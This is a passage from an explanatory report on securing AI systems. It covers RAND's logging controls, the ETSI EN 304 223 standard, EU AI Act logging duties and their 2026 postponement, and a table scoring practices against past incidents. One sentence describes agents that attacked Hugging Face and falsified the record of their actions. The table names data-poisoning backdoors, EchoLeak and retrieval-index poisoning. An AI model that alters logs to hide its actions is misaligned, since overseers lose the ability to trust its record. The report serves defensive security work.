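The research organisation RAND also gives more attention to logs. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a guide and an online tool that suggests security measures based on a user's answers. The guide has four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists secure storage of logs as a task in all four. The measures in RAND's *Operate* include removing sensitive information before the system processes it and keeping logs of all inputs and outputs in a form that reveals tampering. One way is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Such a log would have made it harder for the agents that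 attacked Hugging Face to falsify the record of their actions unnoticed.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also calls for backups that nobody can change, especially for logs. These protect evidence but make it harder to erase a policyholder's letter. The insurer can avoid most of the conflict by putting only a document number and a keyed hash in the permanent log and keeping the letter's text in a separate store that allows deletion.

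RAND's basic measures for systems in operation don't mention embeddings or vector databases. This may be because RAND used an edition of OWASP's list from before OWASP added the entry on them.

The European standards body ETSI takes a broader approach. In April 2025, it published a specification with 13 principles, 72 more detailed provisions and five phases (ETSI, 2025). The specification is based on a voluntary British code, according to the UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. ETSI then turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists software vendors, system integrators and operators as the standard's intended users.

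The standard covers the development, use and retirement of AI systems. But Batzolis and colleagues describe its security analysis as high-level policy guidance, so an insurer would probably still need OWASP's more specific advice to secure its index.

Their own lifecycle model, from August 2026, has 32 stages, including separate ones for the vector database, retrieval, evaluation and monitoring. This makes it harder to overlook a data store. But the paper concentrates on 13 other stages that earlier models had merged or left out, and offers little advice on protecting these four. One of the 13 is retirement, and the researchers warn that a retired system's keys may still work.

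### Logging and cybersecurity under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 15 requires a suitable level of cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality where appropriate, but doesn't mention retrieval indexes or embeddings.

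None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, shortly before they were due to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
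| AI in products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The second date comes from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

The Act wouldn't cover the Indian insurer's claims assistant, but it would cover a European insurer that used AI to set individual prices for life or health insurance. If the European insurer currently deletes its logs after 30 days, keeping them for six months would expose about six times as many entries to theft, assuming steady use. The insurer would have to encrypt the larger store, limit access to it and include it in every search for a customer's data.

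The insurer may not have to keep the full text that long. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. If the insurer keeps the text in a separate log, it could probably comply by keeping only times, document numbers and decisions for six months, but it would need legal advice.

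Logs also can't make up for poor decisions about training data. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the Act, a NIST framework and an international standard. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model development concern decisions, such as which data to use, while all 22 on later stages concern evidence, such as logs and reports. They argue that a company can therefore meet every later requirement without anyone having checked its early decisions. The classification is their own interpretation, but the concern is fair, since logging a poisoned model's answers perfectly doesn't make them correct.

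### Whether organisations follow the guidance

There seems to be no public count of how many organisations follow the 2025 sheet, or study of whether those that do have fewer breaches. OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded its new list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, which shows interest but not that anyone changed a system. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), only 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco sells security products, and the companies judged themselves, so one that doesn't know its embeddings can reveal text might still feel fully equipped.

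Tests of what organisations actually do are more informative. Most of the leaked AWS keys that Truffle Security retested still worked, and none of the organisations that Permiso investigated had turned on full logging. But these organisations had all leaked a key, so they may be more careless than average.

### How the practices would have affected the earlier cases

The table compares practices from the 2025 sheet with the failures described earlier. The verdicts are estimates and assume that the organisation applied the practice properly.

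| Failure | Practice | The practice would have… |
|---|---|---|
| Working keys in public training datasets | Removing sensitive data before publication | **prevented** many leaks, if the filter also looked for keys |
| Images replaced on expired domains | Hash checks | **prevented** it for everyone who checked |
| A backdoor from 250 documents | Adding clean data | **missed** it, because dilution doesn't stop this attack |
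| A backdoor from 250 documents | Provenance records | **limited** it, by identifying affected models once someone found the poison |
| False texts in a retrieval index | Using only trusted sources | **limited** it, because a trusted person could still add a false text |
| EchoLeak | Access controls | **missed** it, because the employee could read both the email and the files |
| Text recovered from embeddings | Access controls | **limited** it, because fewer people could copy the embeddings |
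| The break-in at Hugging Face | Monitoring for unusual activity | **limited** it, as Hugging Face's own alerts did |
| Memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified | Keeping test and training data separate | **limited** it, because copies of the fixes could be hard to find |
| Open logs at DeepSeek and 302.ai | Access controls | **prevented** it, because strangers couldn't have read the logs |
| Prompts stolen from inference providers | Encryption in storage | **missed** it where intruders copied prompts as they arrived |
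| Prompts stolen from inference providers | Replacing personal details | **limited** it, because the prompts would have revealed less |
| Private code in Copilot's answers | Erasing old drives | **missed** it, because the copy was in Bing's cache |
| Deleted ChatGPT conversations kept for a court | Collecting less data | **prevented** it where OpenAI had never stored the prompts |
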